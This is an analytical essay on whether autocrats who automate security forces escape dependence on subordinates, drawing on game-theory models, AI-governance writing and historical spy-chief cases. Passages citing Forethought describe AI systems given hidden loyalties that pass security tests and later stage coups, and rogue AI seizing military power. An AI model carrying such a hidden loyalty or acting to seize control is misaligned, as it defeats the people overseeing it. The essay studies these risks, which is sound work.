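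In a 2023 paper, Egorov and Sonin added repression to the account. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose, presumably because a man who has jailed and killed his opponents can expect worse treatment if he falls. Suppose that the secure ruler in the example would now also lose 100 if he fell, perhaps because he would go to prison. The clever vizier's value drops from 104.5 to 99.5, just below that of the mediocre one, even though the danger of betrayal is the same. The ruler then has subordinates who can't stop him from making disastrous decisions. Egorov and Sonin's examples are Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation.

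In these models, the vizier can betray the ruler only by joining an outside enemy. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the agent can take power for himself and then faces the same problem with his own subordinates. Some rulers in this model have no stable right-hand man, like Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. This is likely when the ruler is too incompetent to be confident of winning a power struggle, or when power is so lucrative that any deputy would want it. Other rulers choose a deputy of moderate ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Only very capable rulers can safely appoint very capable deputies. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power.

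Some indirect evidence suggests that rulers think this way. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* estimates how cabinet ministers' risk of dismissal changed over their careers in postcolonial Sub-Saharan Africa. The risk rose at first, as ministers gained the ability to stage a coup, and dropped once they were fully entrenched. If leaders dismissed ministers only for incompetence, the worst would probably go early and the risk would fall from the start. But leaders may need several years to recognize incompetence, so the initial rise doesn't prove that they feared their ministers.

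### Who would hire him next

Able people may also be less loyal because they can find other work. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a dictator who chooses in each period between a competent and an incompetent subordinate for a task such as running the economy. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. Anyone out of work may get another post after the dictator falls. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal.

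Suppose a post under a dictator is worth 100 to whoever holds it. If the dictator falls, the next ruler would offer an equally good post to a competent subordinate with a probability of 70 per cent and to an incompetent one with a probability of 10 per cent. The competent subordinate therefore expects to lose 30 from the dictator's fall, and the incompetent one 90. If loyal service raises the dictator's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, it is worth 9 to the competent subordinate and 27 to the incompetent one. If the effort it takes is equivalent to a loss of 15, only the incompetent subordinate serves loyally.

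Zakharov finds that dictators who value economic performance highly hire more competent subordinates and lose power sooner. Dictators who care more about the future, or who gain less from competence, hire incompetent subordinates more often. A dictator may therefore last for decades without governing well, and Zakharov notes that long tenures do not go with better economic performance. This only weakly supports his explanation, because a dictator with oil revenue or a loyal army could also last for decades while running the economy badly.

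The same reasoning applies to whole organisations. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that competent armies are dangerous mainly because they often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the ruler. An engineer who can get a job abroad also has less to lose if the ruler falls. He doesn't need the next ruler to employ him, and he can leave while the current one is still in power.

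### Disobedience that looks like bad luck

Officials with good information can also disobey without being caught. *Functionaries of Repression* (Ritter and Tertytchnaya 2025, working draft) models officials who repress with paperwork, such as by refusing protest permits. The regime first sets a limit on protest in a region, above which it will punish the official in charge. Some protests are "ungovernable", meaning they will go ahead whatever the official does, and only a competent official knows when these are coming. The official then decides whether to repress, and the regime sees how much protest there was but not why.

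Suppose the regime tolerates one protest a month, because even loyal governors sometimes face one they can't prevent. A governor who sympathises with the opposition can safely permit one if he knows that activists have planned nothing unstoppable that month, because the regime can't distinguish him from a loyal governor who failed to prevent one. If he didn't know the activists' plans, he might permit one protest, face a second that he couldn't stop, and lose his job. So fear of punishment can keep a disloyal official obedient when he lacks this knowledge, while a disloyal expert can wait until disobeying is safe.

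Ritter and Tertytchnaya also find that disloyal officials are bolder when most of their colleagues are loyal, because the regime is then more likely to blame bad luck. When ungovernable protest is likely nationwide, the regime becomes more lenient, since a strict rule would make it punish loyal officials it wants to keep. An engineer who delayed alerts would be protected in the same way, since the ruler can't dismiss the staff every time the system breaks down.

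To test the model, they used Russian governors' political affiliations and careers to predict how often the authorities repressed opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team each month from January 2017 to March 2018. They also examined which governors' regions refused permits for three days of national protest in 2017. They report that the results support the model. However, affiliations and careers are only rough indicators of private loyalty, and a governor who quietly sympathises with protesters has strong reason to build a career that looks loyal.

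A ruler may use blackmail to get the truth from his subordinates. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) models a leader who relies on reports that he can't verify. The threat to release kompromat, or compromising material, can make a subordinate report more honestly. This can leave both the leader and the subordinate better off, since the leader has more reason to believe the reports. But the material may leak by accident, and working for an organisation known to keep such files can damage a person's reputation even if nothing leaks.

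### When each officer watches the others

The models above have a single agent or treat each official separately. A large crackdown needs many people at once, and each of them wants to know what the others will do. Scott Tyson's *The Agency Problem Underlying the Use of Repression* studies the relationship between a ruler and the people who repress for him. A University of Rochester profile, *Game theorist Scott Tyson puzzles over what makes autocrats successful*, describes his central question as how the ruler compensates these people, whether with money, a say in policy or a reorganisation of the government. Dragu and Gieczewski place his work among studies of coordination and commitment between rulers and their agents.

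A hypothetical example shows how those two problems combine. An officer who obeys an order to shoot gets a reward worth 50 if the regime survives. If it falls, the new government jails him, which is worth −50 to him. If he refuses, he gets 10 either way. He therefore obeys only if he puts the regime's chance of survival above 60 per cent. If the regime survives whenever most officers obey, it is safe as long as each expects the others to obey, and it collapses if each expects them to refuse. This shift in expectations can happen without any change in the officers' pay or weapons. The ruler can't easily prevent it by offering a larger reward, because an officer who puts the regime's chance of survival at 30 per cent would want more than 150, and he doesn't expect the ruler to be there to pay it.

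A ruler therefore has a reason to look secure. *Repressive agent defections* (Frugé 2019) models leaders of different types who use repression partly to make their removal look less likely, and so deter their agents from defecting. Such a crackdown is aimed at the ruler's own officers as well as the opposition.

Tyson cautions that researchers don't yet know what causes repression. In the profile, he says the only robust finding so far is that military regimes repress more. Even that finding leaves the cause unclear, because a strong army may lead a government to repress, or a government that needs repression may have strengthened its army.

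### What the ruler can see and whom he can replace

These models differ on whether competence is dangerous, largely because their assumptions differ about what the ruler knows and what the agent can do next. In Zakharov's model and the viziers model, the dictator can judge subordinates' ability before he hires them, so he can deliberately choose a mediocre one. Dragu and Gieczewski's ruler can't judge ability, so he has to decide whether to pay enough to motivate any agent or to gamble that he has an able one. If a fifth of the agent's takings is safe, a fully competent agent begins to spend on protection once the budget passes a quarter of the ruler's wealth, but an agent half as competent does so only once it passes half. A ruler who can't read code is in much the same position with engineers, because he may try to hire someone mediocre and loyal but get someone capable and disloyal.

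An autocrat may also be unable to judge his agents' work. A dictator who survives a vizier's betrayal knows that it happened, but in Dragu and Gieczewski's model, the ruler cannot see how his agent spends the money until a revolt or a war tests the security forces. By then it may be too late to correct them.

Zakharov's model also assumes that the dictator can always find another subordinate. Dragu and Gieczewski point out that rulers often must keep using the same security forces even after a visible failure, because they have no others. The few people who understand a particular surveillance system may be similarly hard to replace, more like an army than a minister.

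An agent's prospects elsewhere can matter more to the regime's survival than his skill. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model, when a ruler spends three quarters of his wealth on security, the regime has about a 4 per cent chance of survival if the agent is fully competent but has 40 per cent of his takings safely abroad. The chance is about 19 per cent if the agent is half as competent but would lose everything if the regime fell. Engineers whose skills are in demand abroad would resemble the first agent, unless the ruler can stop them or their savings from leaving.

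The vizier needs no soldiers of his own to betray the ruler, because the enemy he joins has troops. He contributes knowledge of when the ruler is weak, and an engineer who runs the ruler's surveillance system might have that knowledge too.

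## The dispute over whether automation removes the hazard

Some writers expect that a ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines will escape the danger that the formal models describe, because a machine needs no salary and has no family to protect. Others reply that he will have to trust whoever builds and runs the machines.

### Machines that need no reward

Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, argued in a 2016 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva that these weapons could free autocrats from dependence on their soldiers. Most of the debate about such weapons concerned wars between states, but she thought authoritarian governments would have strong reasons to buy them for use at home. She drew on the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors that a leader survives by rewarding his "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in power. He has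 to satisfy those who carry out his violence, because they could bring him down if they became discontented. Weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and social media could do the same work without being rewarded with money or status. The ruler might even use them to frighten the rest of his coalition into supporting him, which would be cheaper than paying them.

Roff granted the objection that leaders need large institutions whose members expect something in return. But she pointed out that every authoritarian regime so far had relied on human beings to terrorise the population, so we can't infer from history how a regime without them would fare. She also considered the objection that people eventually rise up against such rule. She replied that whether they do depends on the type of regime, its resources, its foreign aid and its technology, and that even a few successful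 regimes would tempt other rulers to follow.

These replies show that a ruler might manage without human enforcers, but they leave open who would keep the machines working. Roff expected states that couldn't develop autonomous weapons to buy them openly or on the black market. A ruler who did so would presumably need someone to supply spare parts and software updates.

A reader who commented on Roff's post proposed a less drastic version, in which people still steer the riot-control robots remotely. The operators could be fewer than the riot police they replace, and the regime could use digital records to supervise them closely. They would work unarmed in a handful of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could manage many of them. This would reduce the number of people who can endanger the ruler, but the ruler would depend heavily on the loyalists, since anyone who controls a building also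 controls the robots operated from it.

Soldiers also restrain a ruler through conscience. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that AI would have no such limits. A soldier with no wish to rule may still refuse to fire on a crowd, so a ruler who paid his army well enough to curb its ambition would still have a reason to automate it.

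*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers the security forces' ambition and conscience together. It argues that governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. If a government mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, the forces may overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, as an organisation or individually. Automation would weaken both checks. It would also weaken the threat of revolution, since a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early.

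They draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue. A ruler with oil depends less on taxpayers and can spend the money on keeping the army and the social elite loyal, but he still needs the army. If AI both generated the state's income and policed its streets, a ruler would have much less reason to please anyone.

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, go furthest. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only him. If the remaining human workers went on strike, AI could do their jobs. He could even replace the people who had helped him seize power, who are usually among the greatest threats to a new ruler. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about the armed forces. They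 expect militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but think competition could push them to rush such systems into use without adequate safeguards.

If an AI workforce existed and obeyed reliably, it would be hard to dispute that automation removes the hazard, because the bargaining in the formal models arises only with agents that have interests of their own. The doubtful assumption is reliable obedience. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments will want AI officials because such systems do not form independent power bases or engage in corruption "if successfully controlled". Somebody has to establish that control and check that it lasts, and an autocrat is unlikely to be able to do either himself.

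### The people behind the machines

Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier make the opposing case in *The AI Autocrat* (Foreign Affairs, October 2026). The extract in Schneier's *Essays* (2026) opens with Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television who burst onto the set of the evening news in March 2022 with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Nobody has protested against the war on Russian television since. Tighter security and fear explain part of this, but Margarita Simonyan, head of the state network RT, has said that a growing number of its presenters are artificial. She was pleased that they need no salary and that the police won't search their homes.

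Gunitsky calls this alignment by substitution, because the ruler replaces an unreliable subordinate with a machine. Some governments plan to do it on a much larger scale. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

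The ruler can also keep his subordinates and use AI to watch them, which Gunitsky calls alignment by monitoring. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, made a similar suggestion to Truex: a government that gets its information from machines may depend less on people who have reasons to distort it. But officials may resist. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, apparently because it was effective and they still had enough power to get rid of it. A ruler who had already replaced most of those officials would face less resistance, so substitution might make monitoring easier.

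Gunitsky and Schneier accept that AI offers autocrats both of these routes. But they object that the ruler exchanges a large group of people he partly understands for a small group of maintainers whose work he can't evaluate. These "digital praetorians" could decide which threats the ruler hears about and in what form. They could also adjust the software that selects posts to suppress and people to arrest, without anyone in the palace noticing.

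Gunitsky and Schneier's main scenario is a coup attempt. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow, and Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier expect a future ruler in the same position to learn of the danger from intercepted messages sorted by software, cameras with recognition systems, and dashboards that combine reports from the regions. Engineers in league with the challenger could delay or degrade all of these, leaving the ruler without reliable information when he most needed it.

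Security chiefs have always been able to withhold or delay reports. Automation gives the people who run the system the same power, and may concentrate it. A ruler with three rival intelligence agencies gets three accounts of the same event, and he will notice if one is missing or late. If all three agencies feed their reports into one system, a single team can delay everything. The ruler could avoid this by running separate systems with separate staff, but he would lose some of the savings that made automation attractive.

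Forethought itself raises a more serious problem for the removal argument. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone who builds an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test, then carry out a coup for their maker once the army deployed them. Officials or foreign enemies might arrange this, but Davidson and colleagues see the greatest risk in the leaders of AI projects, especially those who have already replaced their own employees with loyal AI. Such a leader could order the AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into its successors without any other human knowing.

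Human conspirators have to recruit people one at a time, and any recruit may talk. But a whole AI workforce may be derived from a few systems, so anyone who corrupts those few could control the rest and use the workforce for their own purposes instead of the ruler's. It will take experiments to find out how often testers can detect such hidden loyalties, but a ruler who can't detect them has to take the builders' word that the systems are safe to use.

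### What can engineers do without troops?

Engineers lack the Praetorian Guard's weapons, and this is the most important weakness in comparing the two. An engineer who alters a police wanted list may get an innocent man arrested, but if he adds the ruler's name, the officers will check with their superiors. As long as police and soldiers carry out the orders, engineers can mislead them but can't easily command them.

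In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) also doubts that AI systems that turned against their owners could overthrow a government by force. He thinks seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk who disagrees. She argues that governments and militaries may come to depend fully on AI systems, and that a rogue group of them could then seize power. Disloyal engineers are a different threat from rogue AI systems, but they too would start with access to code and no soldiers.

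The answer depends largely on how far automation has gone. Where people still carry the guns, Steckler's doubts apply fully to engineers. Where machines make the arrests and guard the palace, whoever can change which orders they accept has control of the only force on the streets. An engineer could therefore gain more by betraying a ruler who has replaced more of his soldiers with machines.

Short of that point, an engineer can sell his help to a rival who does have troops, much as the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model joins an outside enemy. Suppose power is worth 10,000 to a rebellious general, whose coup has a 30 per cent chance of success if the ruler is warned early and a 50 per cent chance if he isn't. The general would pay the engineer up to 2,000 (the extra 20 percentage points multiplied by 10,000) to delay the alert. If there is an even chance that a loyal governor will ring the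 palace anyway, the delay is worth only 1,000. Delaying alerts is therefore more useful for hiding a plot among a dozen officers than for hiding an armoured column on a motorway, which anyone with a telephone can report.

The general and the engineer also have to trust each other. Once in power, the general would have little reason to pay a man who has shown that he sells access to rulers. The engineer will therefore want his money first, and large payments leave traces. He may still help out of conviction or to be on the winning side, in which case the general's offer matters less.

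Engineers could also stand aside, as the Tunisian army did in 2011, though their absence would usually take longer to hurt the ruler. Hiring more engineers weakens their bargaining position but increases the risk of sabotage. If any one of twenty engineers can run a system or corrupt it, the ruler is safe from a walkout unless all twenty leave, but he has to trust every one of them.

### An invented example

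Gunitsky and Schneier do not estimate the cost of keeping engineers loyal, and neither do the writers who think automation removes the problem. The following example is not taken from any of them and uses made-up numbers, but it shows which quantities determine whether a ruler gains by replacing soldiers with engineers.

Suppose the ruler pays each agent a yearly premium, w, on top of what the agent could earn elsewhere. A loyal agent collects it every year. He values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, so all his premiums together are worth w + δw + δ²w and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − δ). If he betrays the ruler, he gives up the premiums, and with probability q he gains something worth B. He therefore stays loyal if

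w/(1 − δ) ≥ qB.

If δ is 0.9, the left side is ten times the yearly premium, so the ruler has to pay each agent a tenth of qB every year.

Suppose a ruler has an army of 100,000 soldiers, each of whom can expect to gain 20 from betrayal. To keep them loyal, the ruler must pay each a premium of 2, or 200,000 in all. Machines and 200 engineers then replace the army. Each engineer has skills and access that no soldier had and can expect to gain 1,000 from betrayal, so each needs a premium of 100. That is fifty times a soldier's premium, but the total is only 20,000. On these numbers, automation cuts the cost of loyalty by nine tenths and considerably reduces the hazard, even though each engineer is far more dangerous than a soldier was.

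This result follows almost entirely from the values chosen for qB. The total cost is always a tenth of the agents' combined expected gain from betrayal, which the example assumes is 2 million for the soldiers and 200,000 for the engineers. The engineers' lower figure is plausible if they can only sell a few hours' delay to somebody with troops. If they could seize the state through its machines, their combined gain might match the army's. Each engineer could then expect 10,000 and would need a premium of 1,000, making the total 200,000, the same as for the soldiers.

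The cost of loyalty could be higher still if any ten of the 200 engineers could take over and share the whole 2 million. The ruler doesn't know which ten to worry about, so he has to make betrayal unattractive to all 200. Each of them could expect 200,000 from joining the plot and needs a premium of 20,000, which makes 4 million altogether, or twenty times what the army cost. A small elite unit within an army could raise the cost of the soldiers' loyalty in the same way. The cost depends on how the number of people the ruler has to pay compares with the number who can bring him down.

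The number of engineers is also uncertain. If the regime has to keep its whole pool of technical talent, as Gunitsky argues, and that means 2,000 people instead of 200, a premium of 100 each comes to 200,000 and the saving disappears. The premium need not be cash. Russia, for example, has offered its IT workers exemption from military service. But most people in the pool never work on the surveillance system and have much less to sell, so a ruler might keep them in the country with a smaller premium than the maintainers need to stay loyal.

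The third quantity is δ, which falls when an agent doubts that the payments will continue. An engineer who thinks the regime may not last, or who expects to emigrate soon, might value next year's premium at half of this year's. His premium then has to rise from 100 to 500. If the soldiers stayed as patient as before, 200 such engineers would cost 100,000, which is half the army's bill.

### Sabotage that nobody notices

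The example so far has assumed that the ruler can see betrayal, but the engineers in Gunitsky and Schneier's scenario may keep their posts because the ruler may never learn that they delayed anything.

Suppose an engineer gains g from one act of sabotage and the ruler catches him with probability d. If he is caught, he keeps this year's premium but loses all later ones, which are worth δw/(1 − δ) to him today. He stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

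w ≥ g(1 − δ)/(dδ).

With δ at 0.9 and a gain of 1, the ruler must pay a premium of 0.22 if he catches half of all sabotage. If he catches one act in a hundred, he must pay 11.1, fifty times as much.

Suppose now that sabotage is worth 1,000, as betrayal was to the engineers above. If the ruler catches one saboteur in a hundred, each engineer needs a premium of about 11,100, and 200 of them cost about 2.2 million. If the ruler catches fewer than about one in nine, the engineers' loyalty costs more than the army's did, even though automation has eliminated 99,800 jobs.

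| Case | Agents | Gain from betrayal, each | Yearly premium, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, open betrayal | 100,000 | 20 | 2 | 200,000 |
| Engineers, open betrayal | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| The same, with the whole talent pool | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 200,000 |
| Engineers who together could gain as much as the army | 200 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Engineers, sabotage caught half the time | 200 | 1,000 | 222 | 44,400 |
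| Engineers, sabotage caught one time in a hundred | 200 | 1,000 | 11,100 | 2.2 million |

Nobody knows the real detection rate, but there are reasons to expect a low one. An engineer can hide sabotage among the ordinary errors that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect of any predictive system. Suppose a system faces forty genuine threats a year and has a 10 per cent chance of missing each one, so it misses four in a typical year. An engineer who deletes the alerts for two others raises the number to six. A system that nobody had tampered with would miss six or more in about one year in five, so even a ruler with a perfect count of the missed threats would have little reason to suspect anyone. He would usually have no such count, because he learns of a missed threat only when it does some damage.

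A crisis would make the detection problem worse. Roberts told Truex about an argument by Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, that censorship and fear keep sensitive opinions out of the data a regime uses to train its models. When people begin to speak openly in a crisis, the models may fail to recognise opinions that were rare in that data. A regime's software might therefore fail during an uprising without any sabotage. That undermines the hope that machines will protect the ruler at such a moment, and it would let a real traitor blame sabotage on gaps in the training data.

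The ruler could deter saboteurs by threatening them with prison as well as dismissal, but only if he can tell sabotage from accident. If he catches one saboteur in a hundred, a punishment a hundred times as large as the gain from sabotage would deter them without extra pay. But if an honest engineer runs the same 1 per cent risk of prison each time the software fails, he gains nothing by being honest and has a strong reason to leave the country. Gunitsky notes that when IT specialists fled Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin responded with privileges instead of threats.

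### One traitor or many

Premiums may not persuade everyone, because some people act from conviction, resentment or fear. The danger to a ruler depends on how many such people it would take to harm him. Suppose that any one of twenty engineers could disable a system on the day of a coup, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty stay loyal is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, which leaves the ruler with about an 18 per cent risk of sabotage.

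If about 1 percent of the soldiers in an army of 100,000 were disloyal, this would hardly trouble an autocrat, because the thousand or so deserters would be scattered among units that still obeyed. Soldiers endanger him when they act together, so he can protect himself by making it hard for them to learn each other's intentions. Preventing engineers from conspiring is not enough, because one may act against him alone.

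The 18 per cent figure assumes that one disloyal engineer is enough and that each engineer decides independently. If every change required the agreement of two engineers, the risk would be only 1.7 per cent, the chance that at least two of the twenty are disloyal. But engineers in one office read the same news and hear the same rumours, so they may all lose faith in the regime in the same week. In the extreme case they all defect together or not at all. The risk is then 1 per cent however many disloyal engineers it takes, and requiring two signatures does not reduce it. The 1 per cent chance that any one engineer is disloyal is itself a guess. At 0.1 per cent each, the risk from twenty engineers is about 2 per cent.

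### If AI maintains the AI

The two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how long the machines will need people. Gunitsky says that AI systems will not run themselves in the foreseeable future, although he mentions that a prominent AI researcher told him they would soon be fully autonomous. Davidson and colleagues write about systems that outperform the best human experts, and such systems could presumably do most of their own maintenance. Gunitsky and Schneier may therefore be right about a ruler who automates his police with the technology of 2026 but wrong about one who does so with later systems.

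If the ruler dismissed engineers, fewer people could walk out or delay an alert. In the example, where any one engineer can sabotage the system, the risk of sabotage falls from 18 per cent with twenty engineers to about 5 per cent with five and 1 per cent with one. But the ruler would also lose the people best able to notice tampering with the software, and only the AI that the last engineer had trained would be left to check his work.

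The ruler would still depend on the original builders after they left, because any hidden loyalty they had built into the system would remain. If each generation of AI designed the next, that loyalty might pass to systems no human had worked on. The machines might also end up serving nobody. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is, until they govern in little more than name. Their concern is mainly with elected governments, but a dictator who had dismissed his soldiers, officials and engineers would have even fewer people to ask whether the advice was sound.

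## Historical cases of security chiefs who threatened their rulers

Long before surveillance software, rulers depended on heads of secret police and intelligence services, who knew a great deal about everyone else through informers, files and wiretaps. Most of these chiefs also commanded armed men. Engineers would have the data but no armed men, so past cases are most useful where they show whether a chief relied on force or on what he knew.

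### Chiefs who relied on armed men

Kim Jae-gyu, who assassinated South Korean president Park Chung-hee, ran the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), which jailed, tortured and framed Park's opponents. The two men came from the same town and had started out together at the military academy. By 1979 Kim was losing influence to Cha Ji-cheol, the head of the presidential bodyguard. When large protests broke out that October, Cha wanted to crush them and Kim advised caution. According to the BBC's *Why is South Korea retrying a spy chief who assassinated a president?*, Kim later testified that Cha had cited three million deaths in Cambodia and said the government could kill a million demonstrators and be fine.

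On 26 October the three men had dinner at a KCIA compound in Seoul. Park criticised Kim for failing to arrest an opposition leader, and they argued until Kim drew a pistol and shot Cha in the hand and Park in the chest. The pistol then failed, so Kim ran out, took a revolver from one of his men, and went back to kill them both. KCIA agents shot the president's guards on Kim's orders.

Kim could kill Park because Park was in Kim's building, behind guards who took Kim's orders. Kim's files and informers had little to do with it. But a few armed agents could not hold the country. Kim had invited the army's chief of staff, Jeong Seung-hwa, to the building next door, and after the shooting the two set off by car for KCIA headquarters. On the way Kim agreed to go to army headquarters instead, where soldiers arrested him soon after midnight. The authorities hanged him the following May.

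Chun Doo-hwan, the general who led the investigation, gained the most. In December his investigators went to Jeong's residence. In the Wilson Center's *Special Statement by the Minister of National Defense*, the minister said they had discovered a fact Kim had been concealing. Chun seized power in the same operation. The investigation gave him a reason to move against his own superior, but he also had troops.

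Kim fired the shots, but his motive remains uncertain. He said he had meant to restore democracy, while Chun's investigators said he was resentful and wanted power. Yang (2023), in *Kim Chae-gyu syndrome*, judges the research inconclusive and thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. Kim had no serious plan for the next day, which fits neither account well. The investigators' account is also suspect because a Seoul court found that they had beaten Kim and given him electric shocks. The court reopened the case in 2025 after that finding, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Assault and Abuse During Investigation*. The verdict is due on 16 December 2026, and prosecutors have asked the judges to uphold the death sentence, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘10·26 사건’ 김재규 재심 12월 선고* (2026).

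In Tunisia, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power from inside the security services without killing anyone. He had run military security and then the national police before he became interior minister in 1986 and prime minister in October 1987. President Habib Bourguiba was 84 and in poor health. On the night of 6 November, seven doctors certified that he could no longer govern. The constitution made the prime minister his successor, and Ben Ali announced the change on the radio the next morning. The National Guard, a paramilitary police force whose commander had joined the plot, secured the palace.

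Bourguiba deliberately kept the army weak and relied on the police, which protected him from the generals but not from Ben Ali, who ran the police. On the night of the 1987 coup, Ben Ali needed some armed men, mainly to stop anyone from interfering while he took over. The medical certificate declaring Bourguiba unfit to govern gave officials a lawful reason to obey Ben Ali, but only because he was already prime minister, so it would not have helped a technician in the interior ministry.

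The order of events is well established, but how they were planned is less clear. In 1999 Fulvio Martini, a former head of Italian military intelligence, told a parliamentary commission that Italy had helped to arrange the succession. This is one man's claim, made twelve years after the event, and he was taking some of the credit for the operation.

Lavrentiy Beria commanded far more men than either of them. After Stalin's death in March 1953, he controlled the Soviet Union's police and secret services, which had their own troops. Stalin had no single successor, and Beria's colleagues were nervous. On 26 June a group of generals arrested him at a meeting of the party leadership, and in December a special court had him shot. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, he was so sure of his position that he did not take his main rivals, Georgy Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev, seriously. They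 plotted against him even though his staff would normally have caught plotters, and they recruited army officers he did not command.

It is doubtful that Beria was about to seize power. A CIA study cites a report of a party document which said that he had moved two divisions of security troops into Moscow for a coup and that the army had countered them. The CIA's information was secondhand, and the party leadership behind the document needed to justify arresting him. His colleagues may have acted simply because they feared what he could do with his troops and files. A security chief's ability to betray others can put him in danger even if he doesn't intend to use it.

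### Chiefs who relied on recordings

Alberto Fujimori was elected president of Peru in 1990, closed Congress two years later, and became increasingly repressive. His adviser Vladimiro Montesinos ran the national intelligence service and, in practice, much of the government. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs Montesinos's methods, largely from his own receipts and videotapes. He tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies. Twenty-five screens on a wall of his office showed live pictures from hidden cameras in the presidential palace, Congress, the courts and elsewhere. He also bribed politicians, judges and the owners of television channels, and filmed many of them taking the money.

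The films incriminated Montesinos too, since they show him handing over the cash. McMillan and Zoido argue that he wanted them for protection. They gave him evidence against anyone who might turn on him, and because they could also destroy the president, Fujimori could not dismiss him.

This arrangement ended on 14 September 2000, when Fernando Olivera, an opposition congressman, played a tape at a press conference of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, 15,000 dollars a month to change sides. A small cable station, Channel N, showed it repeatedly. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, he answered that he could "set the prairie on fire", presumably by releasing more tapes. The government collapsed anyway. Fujimori went to Japan and resigned by fax. Montesinos had plastic surgery and hid in Venezuela, where the authorities caught him.

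The tapes were most useful to Montesinos while nobody else saw them. Releasing them would have ruined him along with everyone else, so the threat was most believable when he was about to lose his post anyway. He also could not be sure that nobody else would get them. McMillan and Zoido say that nobody knows how the Kouri tape left his office. Whoever took it could do as much damage to the regime as Montesinos could, without his rank or budget.

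Montesinos had other resources besides information. By 2000 his agency gave him about 1.1 million dollars a month to spend without explanation, and he had helped ally a discredited army with a president who had no party of his own. So we can't tell from this case what the tapes alone would have achieved. The bribery is better documented than in almost any other regime, because Montesinos kept signed contracts and filmed himself. The explanation for his hold over Fujimori is partly inference, and the words about the prairie come from a reconstruction by his biographers, Sally Bowen and Jane Holligan.

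Wang Lijun, a Chinese police chief, came closer to using information alone. He served Bo Xilai, the Communist Party leader of Chongqing, a municipality of some thirty million people. Bo was a contender for China's top leadership, though not its ruler. Together they installed a system to tap phones and the internet, officially to fight crime and keep order. *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (Ansfield and Johnson, 2012) reports that the tapping reached President Hu Jintao. In August 2011 he took a call from an anti-corruption official visiting Chongqing, and special devices detected that somebody was listening. Investigators from Beijing then focused on Wang, and Bo tried to blame him.

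In November 2011 Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, poisoned Neil Heywood, a British businessman, and told Wang about it. Wang recorded her account, hid the recording from his own officers, and put a friend of Gu's in charge of the case, who concluded that Heywood had drunk himself to death. Early in 2012 Bo removed Wang from his police post, and Wang's aides were interrogated. Wang then went to the American consulate in Chengdu, asked for asylum, and stayed for about 33 hours. He also gave the central authorities his evidence against Gu. Bo lost his post that spring and later received a life sentence.

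By then Wang no longer commanded the police, but he could still harm Bo by taking his evidence to people more powerful than Bo, who already had reasons to want Bo gone. According to Ansfield and Johnson, Wang had already sent two complaints about Bo to the party's discipline commission well before he fled, one of them anonymous. The commission turned down both.

Wang was sentenced to fifteen years in prison. China Daily's *Wang Lijun sentenced to 15 years in jail* (2012) reports that the court showed some leniency because he had provided clues that exposed other people's crimes. The court also found that he had used surveillance on many people without legal approval, but it named none of them in that finding, so it does not confirm that he had wiretapped the president. Ansfield and Johnson base that claim on nearly a dozen people with party ties who spoke anonymously, some of whom may have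 wanted to discredit Bo. Bo himself reportedly said that the interception was a mistake, according to The National. The evidence for the hidden recording is stronger, although a court under the party's control had every reason to focus on a murder rather than on leaders who spied on each other.

### The technicians below them

The people who installed these wiretaps and hidden cameras appear in the record much less often than their chiefs. When they do appear, it is usually because something happened to them.

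The best-known story comes from Boris Bazhanov, who worked in Stalin's secretariat in the 1920s and fled the Soviet Union in 1928. According to Gallerix's summary of *Memoirs of Stalin's Former Secretary*, Bazhanov walked into Stalin's office unannounced and found him listening to other leaders' telephone conversations through a special station. After the Czechoslovak communist who installed the equipment had finished, one of Stalin's aides ordered the secret police to shoot him on an invented charge.

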